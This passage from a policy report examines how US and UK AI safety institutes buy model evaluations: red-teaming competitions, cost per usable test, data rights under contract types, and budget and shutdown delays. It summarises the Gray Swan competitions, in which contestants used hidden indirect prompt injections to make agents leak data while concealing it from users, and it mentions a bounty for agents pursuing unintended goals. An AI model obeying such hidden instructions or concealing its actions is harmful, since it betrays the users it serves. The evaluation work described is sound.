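The public record is much better for competitions in which people attack models. Gray Swan ran its Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI as the main sponsor. Each week it released new tasks that required contestants to make an AI agent break a rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents used simulated tools, so no real records were at risk, and contestants couldn't see which company's model they were attacking.

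*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and UK AISI, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded. An automated judge first ruled on each claimed success, and UK AISI staff reviewed contestants' appeals by hand. The US center was a co-judge.

Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people shared $171,800. More than nine in ten contestants won no money. The top ten took about 31% of the total and also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. The interviews may have been more useful to UK AISI than some of the attacks, since it had watched these people work for a month.

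The second competition covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's final message to its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. UK AISI was again a sponsor, and the US center helped with the analysis.

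Both institutes received the full data, whereas each developer got only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The institutes could therefore compare developers in a way that no single developer could. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives another good reason to take part: human contestants adapt as defenses change, while a fixed set of attacks goes out of date as developers learn to block it.

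Gray Swan has made this second competition a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August 2026, and names both institutes as partners. A regular event works a little like a standing agreement, because Gray Swan sets up the website, rules and judging once, and developers can then add new models quickly. But a model added late gets tested much less. OpenAI's o3 joined near the end of the 2025 challenge, and contestants made only about 14,000 attempts on it, compared with more than 100,000 on each of six other models.

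AI companies increasingly fund these competitions. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes, and Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Industry funding spares the institutes the cost, but they may lose some influence over which tasks the contestants attempt.

### Exercises by NIST and the Pentagon

NIST used volunteers in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. In September and October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise for the pilot, open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled and attacked three language models.

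The tasks were deliberately harmless. People tried to make a television guide reveal how a series ended, a meal planner suggest food that would harm the user, and a travel adviser invent facts. NIST (2025) explains that the television task represented models leaking private or dangerous information.

The exercise also helped find talent. Humane Intelligence drew on the 30 highest scorers to choose the red team for a second event, at a security conference that October. The team tested office software from four companies, with support from a US government partner that the organizers don't name. Late that year, the nonprofit ran a similar exercise with Singapore's media and technology regulator, on bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the approach gives useful results and can spread to other countries, but several of these researchers helped run the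 events.

The Pentagon's AI office had over 200 people from inside the military, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, test three language models on summarizing medical notes and giving medical advice. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the testers found more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Humane Intelligence ran this exercise too. The office had offered a financial bounty in an earlier exercise in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

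| Exercise | Participants | Attempts | Successes or findings | Models | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 22 | $171,800 |
| Indirect prompt injection competition, results published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 13 | $40,000 |
| NIST's ARIA red-teaming, 2024 | 457 enrolled | Not published | Not published as a total | 3 | None reported |
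| Pentagon medical exercise, results published 2025 | Over 200 | Not published | Over 800 | 3 | None reported |

The numbers of successes or findings can't be compared across all four rows, because the Gray Swan competitions counted attacks that passed a judge, while the Pentagon counted possible problems that still needed investigation.

### What a usable test costs

A large number of entries says little about value for money. A better measure is the cost of each test that the institute can use:

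(prizes + administration + review) / accepted entries

The 2025 challenge paid $171,800 in prizes, and Gray Swan and UK AISI kept 4,700 attacks for a permanent benchmark, so the prize money alone was about $37 per attack. The organizers haven't published their other costs. If administration cost $100,000 and an expert spent ten minutes checking each attack at $60 an hour, which adds $47,000, the total would be $318,800, or about $68 per attack.

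That is very cheap, but an attack is only a small part of a test. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the models and the work the organizers did to write the 44 tasks and build the simulated tools.

A bounty for whole tests is far more expensive. This example assumes that a bounty on UK AISI's terms attracts 200 designs, that 40 authors go on to build their tests, and that the institute accepts 20. The administration cost is also an assumption, as is the review time of two hours for each design and 20 hours for each finished test, at £60 an hour.

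| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | 20 × £9,000, the middle of UK AISI's range | £180,000 |
| Computing money | 40 × £2,000 | £80,000 |
| Administration | Assumed | £100,000 |
| Review | 1,200 hours × £60 | £72,000 |
| Total | | £432,000 |
| Cost per accepted test | £432,000 / 20 | £21,600 |

Each test costs more than twice its prize, and the cost per test depends heavily on how many designs the imaginary institute accepts. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a privately run competition for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, which received 295 entries and rewarded nine, about 3%. If the institute accepted only 3% of its 200 designs, it would get six tests at £51,000 each, because it would pay fewer prizes but still have to read every entry.

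### When a crowd is the wrong choice

Some subjects are too dangerous for an open competition. If CAISI offered $10,000 to anyone who could get instructions for making a nerve agent out of a model, the winning entry would contain those instructions. The prize statute also leaves entrants responsible for obeying export and weapons laws, so a well-meaning chemist could get into legal trouble by taking part.

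NIST responded by using harmless substitutes, such as the ending of a television series, but these give rather weak evidence. Developers work much harder to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve agents than from revealing a plot. A contestant who gets the model to reveal the ending may have no chance of getting nerve agent instructions from it, and a model that reliably withholds the ending may still provide those instructions.

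It is better to limit who can take part. The Pentagon used its own medical staff, and Gray Swan runs private competitions for developers in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. But the organizer loses some of the benefit of a prize because it has to decide beforehand whom to trust. It can recover some of that benefit by first running an open contest on harmless tasks, as Humane Intelligence did, and then vetting the people who do best.

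Unreleased models raise a similar problem. The 2025 challenge included several with their names hidden, and seven of the 22 models were still anonymous when Gray Swan published the results. But Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that everything on its public site now has its safeguards on. An institute that wants to know what a model can do without safeguards therefore has to use its own staff, a contractor or a private competition. Timing is less of an obstacle. The 2025 challenge lasted 30 days and the next one three weeks, so either could fit inside a 30-day access window if the organizers had everything ready on the first day.

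The quality of entries is uneven, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. They removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed word would count as new. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that a large set of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. An institute would do better to pay for the first example of each kind of attack than for every success.

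The supply of skilled people may also be shrinking. Gray Swan's early contestants only had to talk a chatbot into saying something it shouldn't. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and the company's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. He said the company had worked hard to keep its community of about 15,000 from declining.

An institute short of staff is probably limited most by how many submissions it can review. The two Gray Swan competitions could handle huge numbers of attempts because software did most of the judging. In 39 of the second competition's 41 tasks, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. No program can check in the same way whether a new test of self-replication measures what its author claims, so a specialist has to read the code, run it and look for ways a model could pass by cheating.

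NIST's pilot shows that human review can be slow even on easy subjects. NIST published its report in November 2025, 13 months after the red-teaming ended. Seven people made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations from red-teamers, ordinary users and scripted prompts. In about 15% of the uncalibrated annotations that reached the question of whether a model had broken its rules, the annotator couldn't decide.

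An institute can pay outsiders to do some of this work. The American statute allows outside judges and an outside administrator, and UK AISI hired Smarter Society. But an institute normally needs a contract or other agreement for that help, and must sign it before the entries arrive.

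## Who owns and may use the tests

Each instrument has its own default rules about who owns a test, who may use it and who may show it to others. Lawyers call these terms data rights, and the data include questions, answer keys, scoring guides and software. Under the American prize statute, for example, the winner of a competition normally keeps the rights to a test and could publish it immediately.

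### Why secrecy and openness conflict

Secrecy matters because a model can learn the answers to a test in training. Suppose a model would score 50% on a biology test it hadn't seen, but its training data included a fifth of the questions with their answers. It gets that fifth right from memory and half of the rest from knowledge, so it scores 20 + 40 = 60%. A leak can also make a model look safer than it is. If a developer trains a model to refuse the leaked questions, the model may still answer similar ones that aren't on the test.

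Scale AI kept its DualChem questions private for this reason. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on those questions without being equally good at the subject.

Running a test can also reveal its questions to the model's developer, because every question passes through the developer's computers unless the institute runs the model on its own. The institute therefore needs the developer to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. That promise has to go in the agreement for access to the model, because a contract with the test's author doesn't bind the developer.

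Outsiders can't check a secret test for errors. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, an expert who answers every question correctly scores only 90%, and nobody outside the institute can find out why. Secrecy is a particular problem for the European Commission because it can fine developers. A developer that challenges a fine will ask to see the test questions behind it, and once it has seen them, the Commission will need new ones.

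An institute can reduce the conflict by showing the test to a few vetted reviewers, publishing a sample, or publishing the whole test after retiring it. It needs the rights to the test to do any of these.

### American contracts

Part 27 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires any contract that involves data to state each side's rights in that data. The detailed data rules apply to every agency except the Defense Department, which has its own.

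The usual clause, *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014), gives the government "unlimited rights" in data that the contractor first produces under the contract, so the agency can use, change, publish or hand over the data for any purpose. The contractor can also use, release and publish the data, unless the law or the contract forbids it. The contractor needs written permission to claim copyright in anything except scientific articles, but it can sell or publish a test without claiming copyright. An agency that uses this clause unchanged gets every right it needs except the right to stop the contractor from selling or publishing the tests.

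The special-works clause, *52.227-17 Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007), solves that problem. It bars the contractor from using, releasing or publishing the new data without written permission, and it lets the government demand the copyright. The contractor must also cover the government's losses if, for example, a question infringes someone's copyright, which might reasonably worry a small nonprofit.

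The rewritten rules still prescribe this clause, although the law firm PilieroMazza wrote that they no longer do. Section 27.409(e) of the official text directs agencies to use it when they mainly want data for internal use or have a specific need to limit distribution. A secret set of questions fits both descriptions. One official example is a compilation of data whose early release could harm an agency's enforcement work, but it excludes data from a contractor's own research or experiments. The results of an uplift study therefore fit less clearly than a list of questions.

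Under a special rule for universities, an agency that hires one for basic or applied research may not restrict reporting of the unclassified results, except where a statute allows it. If CAISSI wants secret test questions from a university, it should buy them as a product, separately from any research contract.

None of these clauses determines what the contractor must deliver. An agency could have unlimited rights in 500 questions and still lack the answer key because nobody listed it in the contract. For experimental and research work, agencies can add a clause that lets them order more data for up to three years after accepting the last delivery, but they must pay the cost of preparing and delivering it.

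Different rules protect material that a contractor developed with its own money. The contractor can often withhold confidential data and supply a description instead. If the agency insists on delivery, it gets "limited rights", which let it use and copy the data inside the government but share them outside only for purposes listed in the contract. For privately funded software, the government gets "restricted rights", which limit use mainly to the computers for which it acquired the software.

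These protections depend on the contractor marking its data with the right notice. If it delivers data without one, the clause treats the government as having unlimited rights. The contractor normally has six months to ask to add the notice, but it can't undo any disclosure made in the meantime. A nonprofit that emails a spreadsheet of old test questions without the notice could lose control of them.

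For commercial software, such as a ready-made testing platform, the government takes the license that ordinary customers get, if that license is lawful and meets the government's needs. The overhaul deleted the standard clauses for commercial software licenses and existing works, according to PilieroMazza. Agencies must now write more of these terms themselves, which gives them more freedom but also more to negotiate.

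The rules are still changing. The government proposed a formal version of Part 27 on 18 September 2026, and Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) warns that the formal proposals go further than the interim text in some places. The same firm's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* reports that many agencies have already signed contracts under the interim text. Two contracts for similar tests could therefore have different terms just because agencies signed them a year apart.

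### Grants and cooperative agreements

The recipient of a grant or cooperative agreement owns what it creates and may copyright it. Under eCFR's *§ 200.315 Intangible property*, the federal rule in force in August 2026, the government gets a free, permanent license to reproduce, publish or use the work for "Federal purposes" and can authorize others to do the same. It can also obtain and publish the data.

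This arrangement suits open research but protects a secret test poorly, because either side can publish. The public can also request the underlying research data under the Freedom of Information Act if an agency relies on published findings to make a binding rule. That will seldom affect CAISI, which issues voluntary guidance, and such requests don't cover trade secrets or commercial information.

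Congress has temporarily blocked the proposed rewrite of the grant rules, which could change what researchers may publish. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rewrite, argues in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the new rules would restrict how research reaches the public. The institute also reports that some agencies are putting parts of the proposal into their own policies, so the block may not protect every grantee.

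The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents on what they invent under federal grants and contracts, and gives the government a free license to use those inventions. A list of biology questions isn't an invention, but a new method of detecting memorized answers might be. Under a contract, an agency may take ownership of an invention if the contractor is not located in the United States, so a British evaluation company has reason to check the patent clause before signing.

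### Joint research and other transactions

CRADAs protect secrets unusually well. The laboratory may not disclose confidential commercial information that its partner supplies. Confidential results of the joint work get five years of protection, even against requests under the Freedom of Information Act. That is long enough for most AI tests, which will probably become too easy for models long before then.

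A CRADA doesn't automatically stop the partner from using its own work elsewhere. FedScoop's report doesn't specify who owns the DualChem questions. If Scale does, it could license them to a developer unless its agreement with NIST forbids it. NIST's scientists couldn't use copyright in their own contributions to stop this, because American copyright doesn't cover work that federal employees write as part of their jobs.

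In an "other transaction" agreement, the parties negotiate all these terms, and neither the standard data clauses nor Bayh-Dole applies. A common compromise in defense work lets the government use and share the results for its own purposes and leaves commercial sales to the company. That arrangement suits a drone better than an AI test, because the test's most likely commercial customers are the developers whose models it is supposed to measure.

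### British and European terms

British departments' standard terms usually give the department ownership of anything new that a supplier creates. The supplier keeps its earlier work and licenses it to the department. Individual orders can set their own ownership terms, as DSIT's order with RAND Europe did. In its 2024 bounty, UK AISI offered to either buy or license agent scaffolding.

The notice for the European Commission's six-lot tender doesn't mention ownership, but the Commission's usual service contract gives the EU ownership of new results and a free license to any older material they include.

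The tender covers both private and public tests, which together help detect memorization. If a model scores 80% on a public test and 55% on a private one of equal difficulty, it was probably trained on the public questions. This comparison stops working if the private questions are published or leaked.

The table shows the usual position for a newly written test, except in the third and fourth rows, which cover material the supplier already had. Contracts can change most of these terms.

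| Instrument | Owner | Government license | Power to publish | Power to keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contract, general clause | Contractor, with limits on claiming copyright | Unlimited | Both sides | Neither can silence the other |
| US contract, special-works clause | Government, if it asks for the copyright | Unlimited | Government, or contractor with permission | Government |
| US contract, limited-rights data | Contractor | Use inside government, plus listed purposes | Contractor | Contractor |
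| US commercial software | Supplier | Ordinary customer's license | Supplier | Supplier |
| US grant or cooperative agreement | Recipient | Federal purposes | Both sides | Neither can silence the other |
| US CRADA | Each side owns its own inventions; the agreement settles the rest | As agreed | As agreed | Strong for partner's secrets; up to five years for joint results |
| US other transaction | As negotiated | As negotiated | As negotiated | As negotiated |
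| US prize | Entrant | None without written consent | Entrant | Entrant |
| UK contract, standard terms | Department | Broad license to supplier's earlier work | Department | Department |
| Commission service contract | EU | Free license to older material | Commission | Commission |

The table leaves out memoranda because they usually transfer no rights. Two institutes that want to exchange tests under a memorandum need a binding confidentiality clause.

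### One set of biology questions

Suppose a testing institute contracts with a nonprofit for 400 new questions about laboratory work with viruses. The nonprofit adds 100 unpublished questions that it had already written with its own money. A developer then offers to buy the whole set, an allied institute asks for a copy, and the testing institute wants another contractor to write a harder version.

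For the 400 new questions, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Instrument | May the nonprofit sell them to a developer? | May the institute share them with an ally? | May another contractor extend them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contract, general clause | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Yes | Yes |
| US contract, special-works clause | Only with written permission | Yes | Yes |
| US commercial purchase | Usually | Only if the license allows it | Only if the license allows it |
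| US grant or cooperative agreement | Usually | If it serves a federal purpose | If it serves a federal purpose |
| US CRADA | Yes, unless the agreement forbids it | Only if the agreement allows it | Only if the agreement allows it |
| US other transaction | As negotiated | As negotiated | As negotiated |
| UK contract, standard terms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commission service contract | No | Yes | Yes |

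Under a grant, the nonprofit also has to keep using the questions for the purpose of the award and get approval before it encumbers them. It could probably grant one developer an ordinary license, but it might not be allowed to promise a developer exclusive control. What counts as a "federal purpose" is also open to argument. Joint testing of a dangerous model with UK AISI seems to qualify, but giving a British colleague a useful set of questions may not.

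The 100 old questions need separate treatment in an American contract. The standard definition of limited-rights data covers only data about "items, components, or processes", which fits a biology question poorly. The agency can adopt an alternate definition that covers any confidential data developed at private expense. It can then require delivery of the questions and list the outsiders who may see them, such as other contractors in the same program. The list can also include foreign governments if sharing serves American interests.

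If the agency uses the special-works clause for the whole contract, it gets unlimited rights in all the data delivered, including the 100 old questions. The nonprofit should therefore insist on a different clause for those questions. The rules allow two data clauses in one contract as long as the contract makes clear which work each clause covers.

SecureBio could face this problem because it writes biological evaluations for both CAISI and the European Commission. It can license its older tests to both. But if the American contract used the special-works clause, SecureBio would need permission to reuse its new questions for the Commission. Under the Commission's usual terms, it would also need permission to reuse questions written for the Commission in its work for CAISI. The two governments could end up paying the same experts twice to write similar questions.

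### Sharing tests between governments

Sharing a test would save money, but every extra copy increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each institute that holds a test has a 5% chance of leaking it each year. The chance of a leak over three years is then about 14% with one holder and about 46% with four. Sharing a test that costs $300,000 might still be worthwhile, since four institutes would otherwise spend $1.2 million in total. But they would need to plan for a replacement.

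Contractors add to the risk because their staff also keep copies. American agencies can label some sensitive material "controlled unclassified information", and security rules then apply to it. A proposed regulation would give contractors 72 hours to report an incident involving such information, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment*. That could be too long for a leaked test if the institute is using the questions on an unreleased model that week.

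Owning a test outright doesn't fully protect it from disclosure either. Anyone can request an American agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts classified material and confidential information from companies, but an unclassified test that the government owns may not fit either exemption. An agency that plans to keep such a test secret for years should ask its lawyers which exemption it would rely on.

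An institute can sometimes let an ally benefit from a test without giving it the questions. The simplest way is for the institute to run the test and send the ally the scores, though the developer must agree to let both institutes have the results. NIST's joint research with OpenMined on confidential testing may produce a better method. UK AISI might then run an American test on a model in London without being able to read the questions.

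The institutes can also get the same material from a third party, as they did with the attacks from Gray Swan's second competition. Neither institute then needs the other's permission to use it.

### Should the government own its tests?

The best argument for government ownership is that the institute can reuse a test on every new model and ask any contractor, not only the author, to improve it. The institute can also stop the author from selling the test to a developer.

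Contractors charge more when they give up these rights. Suppose a contractor spends $300,000 writing a test and expects to earn $100,000 by licensing it to other customers. If it keeps the rights, it can offer the test to the government for $200,000. But if one of those customers ruins the test, the government has to spend $300,000 on a new one. The discount is worth taking only if licensing adds less than a one-in-three chance that the test will be ruined. A license to another government would probably meet that condition, but a license to a developer that trains models probably wouldn't unless the developer accepted strict limits on how it used the test.

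Some good groups may refuse to bid if they lose the rights to everything they write. Academics need publications, and a nonprofit that can't reuse its work has to start again for each customer. Contractor ownership also helps with upkeep, since a group with several customers has a reason to correct mistakes and write harder questions, while CAISSI could own a test and have nobody free to maintain it.

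The government and the contractor should probably divide the rights to the work. The government should control the questions and answers, because they are worthless once they leak. The contractor can keep its general tools, such as its evaluation harness, and license the government to use and change them. Developers gain little from seeing these tools, so the contractor can sell them to others without spoiling the test.

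Secrecy can also be temporary. The American rules on special works let an agency set a time limit on the restrictions it places on a contractor. The agency could keep a test private for two years, or until it becomes too easy for models, and then let the authors publish the test and their paper so that other researchers can check the results.

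## Budget dates, approvals and reorganizations

Even when a testing institute has found a supplier and agreed who will own the tests, it can't sign a contract until it has money it may legally spend and approval to spend it. A lawmaker's deadline or a minister's review can delay a purchase that the institute's staff finished preparing weeks earlier.

### When money becomes available

The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, and officials may not commit money that Congress hasn't provided. Congress often hasn't approved full-year funding by then, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. These laws generally forbid "new starts", activities that weren't funded the year before. Under a continuing resolution, CAISI could keep buying biology questions, but it couldn't begin a large program that existed only in the president's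 budget request.

When Congress provides money for a single fiscal year, an agency may use it only for that year's genuine needs. A set of 300 test questions counts as one product, so the agency pays for all of it with money from the year it signs the contract, even if some questions arrive later. A red team on call is a continuing service, so the agency normally pays for each month with money from the year in which that month falls. However, a statute lets agencies use the first year's money for up to 12 months of service, so a contract signed on 1 September can run until the end of the next August.

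This rule mostly doesn't apply to NIST because the agency's main research money doesn't expire. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests that money "to remain available until expended" and shows $81.0 million left over from fiscal year 2025 for use in 2026.

After the president signs a budget, NIST drafts a spending plan, which the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review and Congress must approve before the funds reach NIST, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025). On 11 June 2025, more than eight months into the fiscal year, NIST could still give only an estimated date for that approval.

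The next year was similar. The president signed NIST's 2026 budget on 23 January 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, *Gil on the Hill February 2026*, 2026), 114 days after the fiscal year began. In March, Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) listed the spending plan as under review by the executive branch. Their June *NIST Budget Update* (2026) has the same entry, though the review may have ended by then. The review might explain why no request for quotations from model hosts appeared that spring, but NIST hasn't given a reason.

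In Britain the deadline is 31 March, when the financial year ends. Departments can't automatically keep unspent money, although the Treasury may let them carry a limited amount into the next year if they ask in time. UK AISI's contracts show the effect. Faculty's safeguards survey and Smarter Society's evaluation fund both ended on 31 March 2025, so neither supplier could have worked under those contracts on a model that arrived after that date. The year-end was also the reason for the break clause in DSIT's capture-the-flag order.

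### What the American center can spend

Congress has capped the center's funding without guaranteeing an amount. A coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025) puts the cap at $10 million a year under the law then in force. For 2026, the congressional agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which "up to" $10 million may go through the center. House members who asked for more money, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), treat the $10 million as the center's allocation.

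| Fiscal year | Status | All NIST AI work | The center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted, full-year continuing resolution | $51 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $56 million | Up to $10 million, though NIST counts $11 million |
| 2027 | Requested | $73 million | $27 million |

The $27 million and the figures for all AI work come from NIST's submission. NIST's June slides list $28 million instead of $27 million, with no explanation of the difference.

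The administration wants the increase mainly for rapid testing, which would get $11 million. NIST's submission also breaks down the requested $16.05 million by type of spending:

- $2.96 million for research and development contracts
- $2.13 million for other services from outside the government
- $0.83 million for grants and similar payments

That makes $5.9 million for outside work, or 37% of the increase. It would pay for about 17 orders the size of SecureBio's, but some of it would probably go to things like computing or office support. Pay and benefits for new staff would take another $5.1 million. NIST doesn't publish a similar breakdown of the center's existing $11 million, so the center's total outside spending is unknown.

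NIST predicts that the center would publish eight rapid testing reports in 2027 with the $16 million increase and four without it. The center would also use the money for research, and it does much of its testing in private, so the increase would buy more than four extra reports, which would be a poor bargain on their own.

None of this increase is law yet. Fiscal year 2027 began under the stopgap law that froze the new grant rules until 11 December, which is presumably also when the law expires. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give the center a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but the committee postponed possible changes to that figure, Roll Call (2026) reported. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later, so the bill alone wouldn't allow the center to sign a contract.

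More money alone may not produce many more contracts. NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51 million for AI in 2025, leaving a quarter uncommitted. The late spending plan and the loss of staff are plausible causes.

### Approval under Executive Order 14222

When NIST announced in April 2025 that it planned to buy chemical and biological evaluations, it told bidders that it did not yet have all the approvals it needed under Executive Order 14222. Without them, it could not award a contract and might have to cancel the purchase, and it would not pay bidders for the time they had spent.

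President Trump had signed the order on 26 February as part of a cost-cutting drive by the Department of Government Efficiency, known as DOGE. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), gave each agency head several tasks, to be done in consultation with a DOGE team leader:

1. Review all existing contracts and grants within 30 days, and end or change them where appropriate. Money for educational institutions and foreign entities came first.
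2. Review the agency's contracting rules and staff within the same 30 days. During that time the agency could not authorize new contracting officers unless its head thought it necessary.
3. Issue guidance on signing new contracts and changing old ones. Until then, the agency head could approve new contracts case by case.
4. Build a system to record every payment with a short written justification, and require staff to write the justification before approving the payment.

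The order also froze most government payment cards for 30 days, which would have stopped the center from using one to hire a chemist for an afternoon. It set no permanent requirement that a particular official approve every new contract, so the approvals NIST was waiting for probably came from how the Commerce Department carried out the order. NIST's announcement doesn't describe them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to approve many NOAA contracts and extensions worth more than $100,000, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). NOAA staff said dozens of contracts were waiting for a signature. The Commerce Department signed an extension for the software behind every local weather forecast only hours before the old contract ran out. Scientific American's *NOAA Has 'Ground to a Halt' amid Backlog of Unsigned Contracts* reported that the backlog later grew to hundreds.

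NIST is in the same department as NOAA, and Scientific American describes the review as covering any contract above $100,000. SecureBio's order was worth more than three times that. But there is no public evidence that any NIST evaluation contract waited for Lutnick's review, and NOAA's experience can't be used to estimate any delay at NIST.

In this case, the approvals could have added at most a few weeks to an ordinary review. NIST awarded the agreements 58 days after quotes were due, and that period also included scoring and paperwork. The earlier deadline extensions seem to have had other causes.

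The warning may have discouraged small organizations from bidding. A large consultancy can absorb the cost of a wasted quote, but a nonprofit with a dozen staff may reasonably decide not to spend three weeks preparing one when the government might cancel the purchase for reasons unrelated to its bid. NIST hasn't published how many quotes it received, so we can't tell whether the warning put anyone off.

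Agency heads could exempt a contract or a whole part of an agency in writing, and the order already excluded spending on public safety and the military. Tests of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons seem a good candidate for an exemption. The only loss would have been some oversight by people who probably had little basis for judging such tests.

### An order dated during the shutdown

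Funding for much of the government ran out at 11:59 pm on 30 September 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Notification of Lapse in Appropriations* (2025). Agencies without other money had to stop all but essential work. The lapse lasted 43 days. Agencies were reopening by 13 November, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice to NRC Contractors Regarding the Lapse in Appropriations* (2025).

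Some contractors could keep working. The Commerce Department (2025) told suppliers to eight of its bureaus and offices, not including NIST, that they could continue under existing contracts until they needed technical direction from the government. Service contractors could expect to work for up to two weeks on existing instructions. An undated NIST notice, written after an unspecified lapse, describes a similar approach. Contracts generally continued if they had enough money and needed no government buildings or active supervision, but the staff who administer contracts were unavailable.

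Whether evaluation work can continue therefore depends heavily on the stage of the job. A biologist with a clear brief could have kept writing questions through most of October. A red team would have had to wait if it needed CAISI to open an account on an unreleased model, or to decide whether a finding was too dangerous to write down.

Federal Compass dates SecureBio's $331,800 order to 17 October, the 17th day of the funding lapse, when new orders should have been even harder to place. On 30 October the Commerce Department (2025) told furloughed staff that it could make no further financial commitments except for essential work and the shutdown itself.

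Leftover money is the most likely explanation. The Commerce Department's shutdown plan, quoted in Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025), let certain CAISI activities continue if they had funding "other than annual appropriations". NIST's research money doesn't expire, and its AI work alone had $12.8 million uncommitted from 2025, almost 39 times the cost of the order. The department's earlier *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2021) also let the patent office and some Census Bureau work continue on prior-year money.

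NIST also planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees working during a shutdown (Friedman, 2025, *Shutdown plans*). The plan doesn't show whether those employees included the contracting officer for this order.

The order's number suggests that NIST issued it after 30 September, because federal contract numbers include the fiscal year of issue, and this one has 26 where the August agreement has 25. This makes it less likely that NIST signed the order before the lapse and set a later start, though that remains possible because Federal Compass gives only an "effective date". The money could also have come from another agency. NIST hasn't named the source, so the leftover-money explanation is still an inference, though a fairly strong one.

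The shutdown also led to layoffs. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 16 October that the Commerce Department had dismissed between 440 and 600 people, fewer than 40 of them at NIST, and that a judge had temporarily blocked the firings. There is no evidence that the layoffs affected CAISI's evaluators.

Payment can stop without a government shutdown. In July 2026, NIST (2026) warned contractors that it would stop accepting invoices on 12 September while it changed invoicing systems, and that it expected the new system to open on 21 October. A small evaluation group that finished a job on 12 September would have had to pay its staff for 39 days before it could send the bill.

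### New names and fewer staff

The American center changed its name in June 2025, two weeks before quotes were due in its largest known purchase of evaluations. The purchase survived, probably because it suited the new mandate. CIO Dive quotes Lutnick as wanting the center to understand what AI systems can do and find vulnerabilities and threats in them, and a test for biological weapons knowledge fits that description.

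NIST changed the description of the work five days before the Commerce Secretary announced the new center. It may have been preparing for the new mandate or just answering bidders' questions.

The renaming in autumn 2026 seems to have had even less effect on contracts. According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which introduced the term "super intelligence", leaves existing contracts and grants unchanged unless an agency changes them. The order also starts work on a new legal definition. If Congress adopts one that covers different systems, old and new contracts might not apply to the same models. Meanwhile, a supplier that searches for tenders containing "artificial intelligence" could miss some that use the new term.

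The House bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would keep the initials CAISI.

Renaming can create paperwork when an agreement depends on the old description. Members of NIST's AI consortium had to sign amendments in 2026, though probably more because the consortium's aims had widened than because its name had changed.

Staff losses probably mattered more than name changes. Szakal reported that NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. Axios wrote that many employees of the AI center had left earlier that year. NIST's AI work had 81 authorized positions in 2025 but only the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. Each purchase needs a scientist to describe the job and check the result, and someone to handle the contract, so fewer staff should mean slower buying. However, no public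 record links a particular delay to a particular departure.

The British institute changed its name in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Its contracts were with DSIT, whose name and legal status didn't change, so suppliers kept the same customer. DSIT awarded its tender for chemical and biological evaluations that month.

Two other planned purchases apparently ended around the time of these changes. NIST's March 2025 search for evaluators of AI research skills led to no known award, and DSIT apparently never opened the £19.5 million framework it had proposed that January. Neither buyer has explained why. New priorities could have ended both, but so could cost, a lack of staff or a change of mind about the method.

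### Working around the budget year

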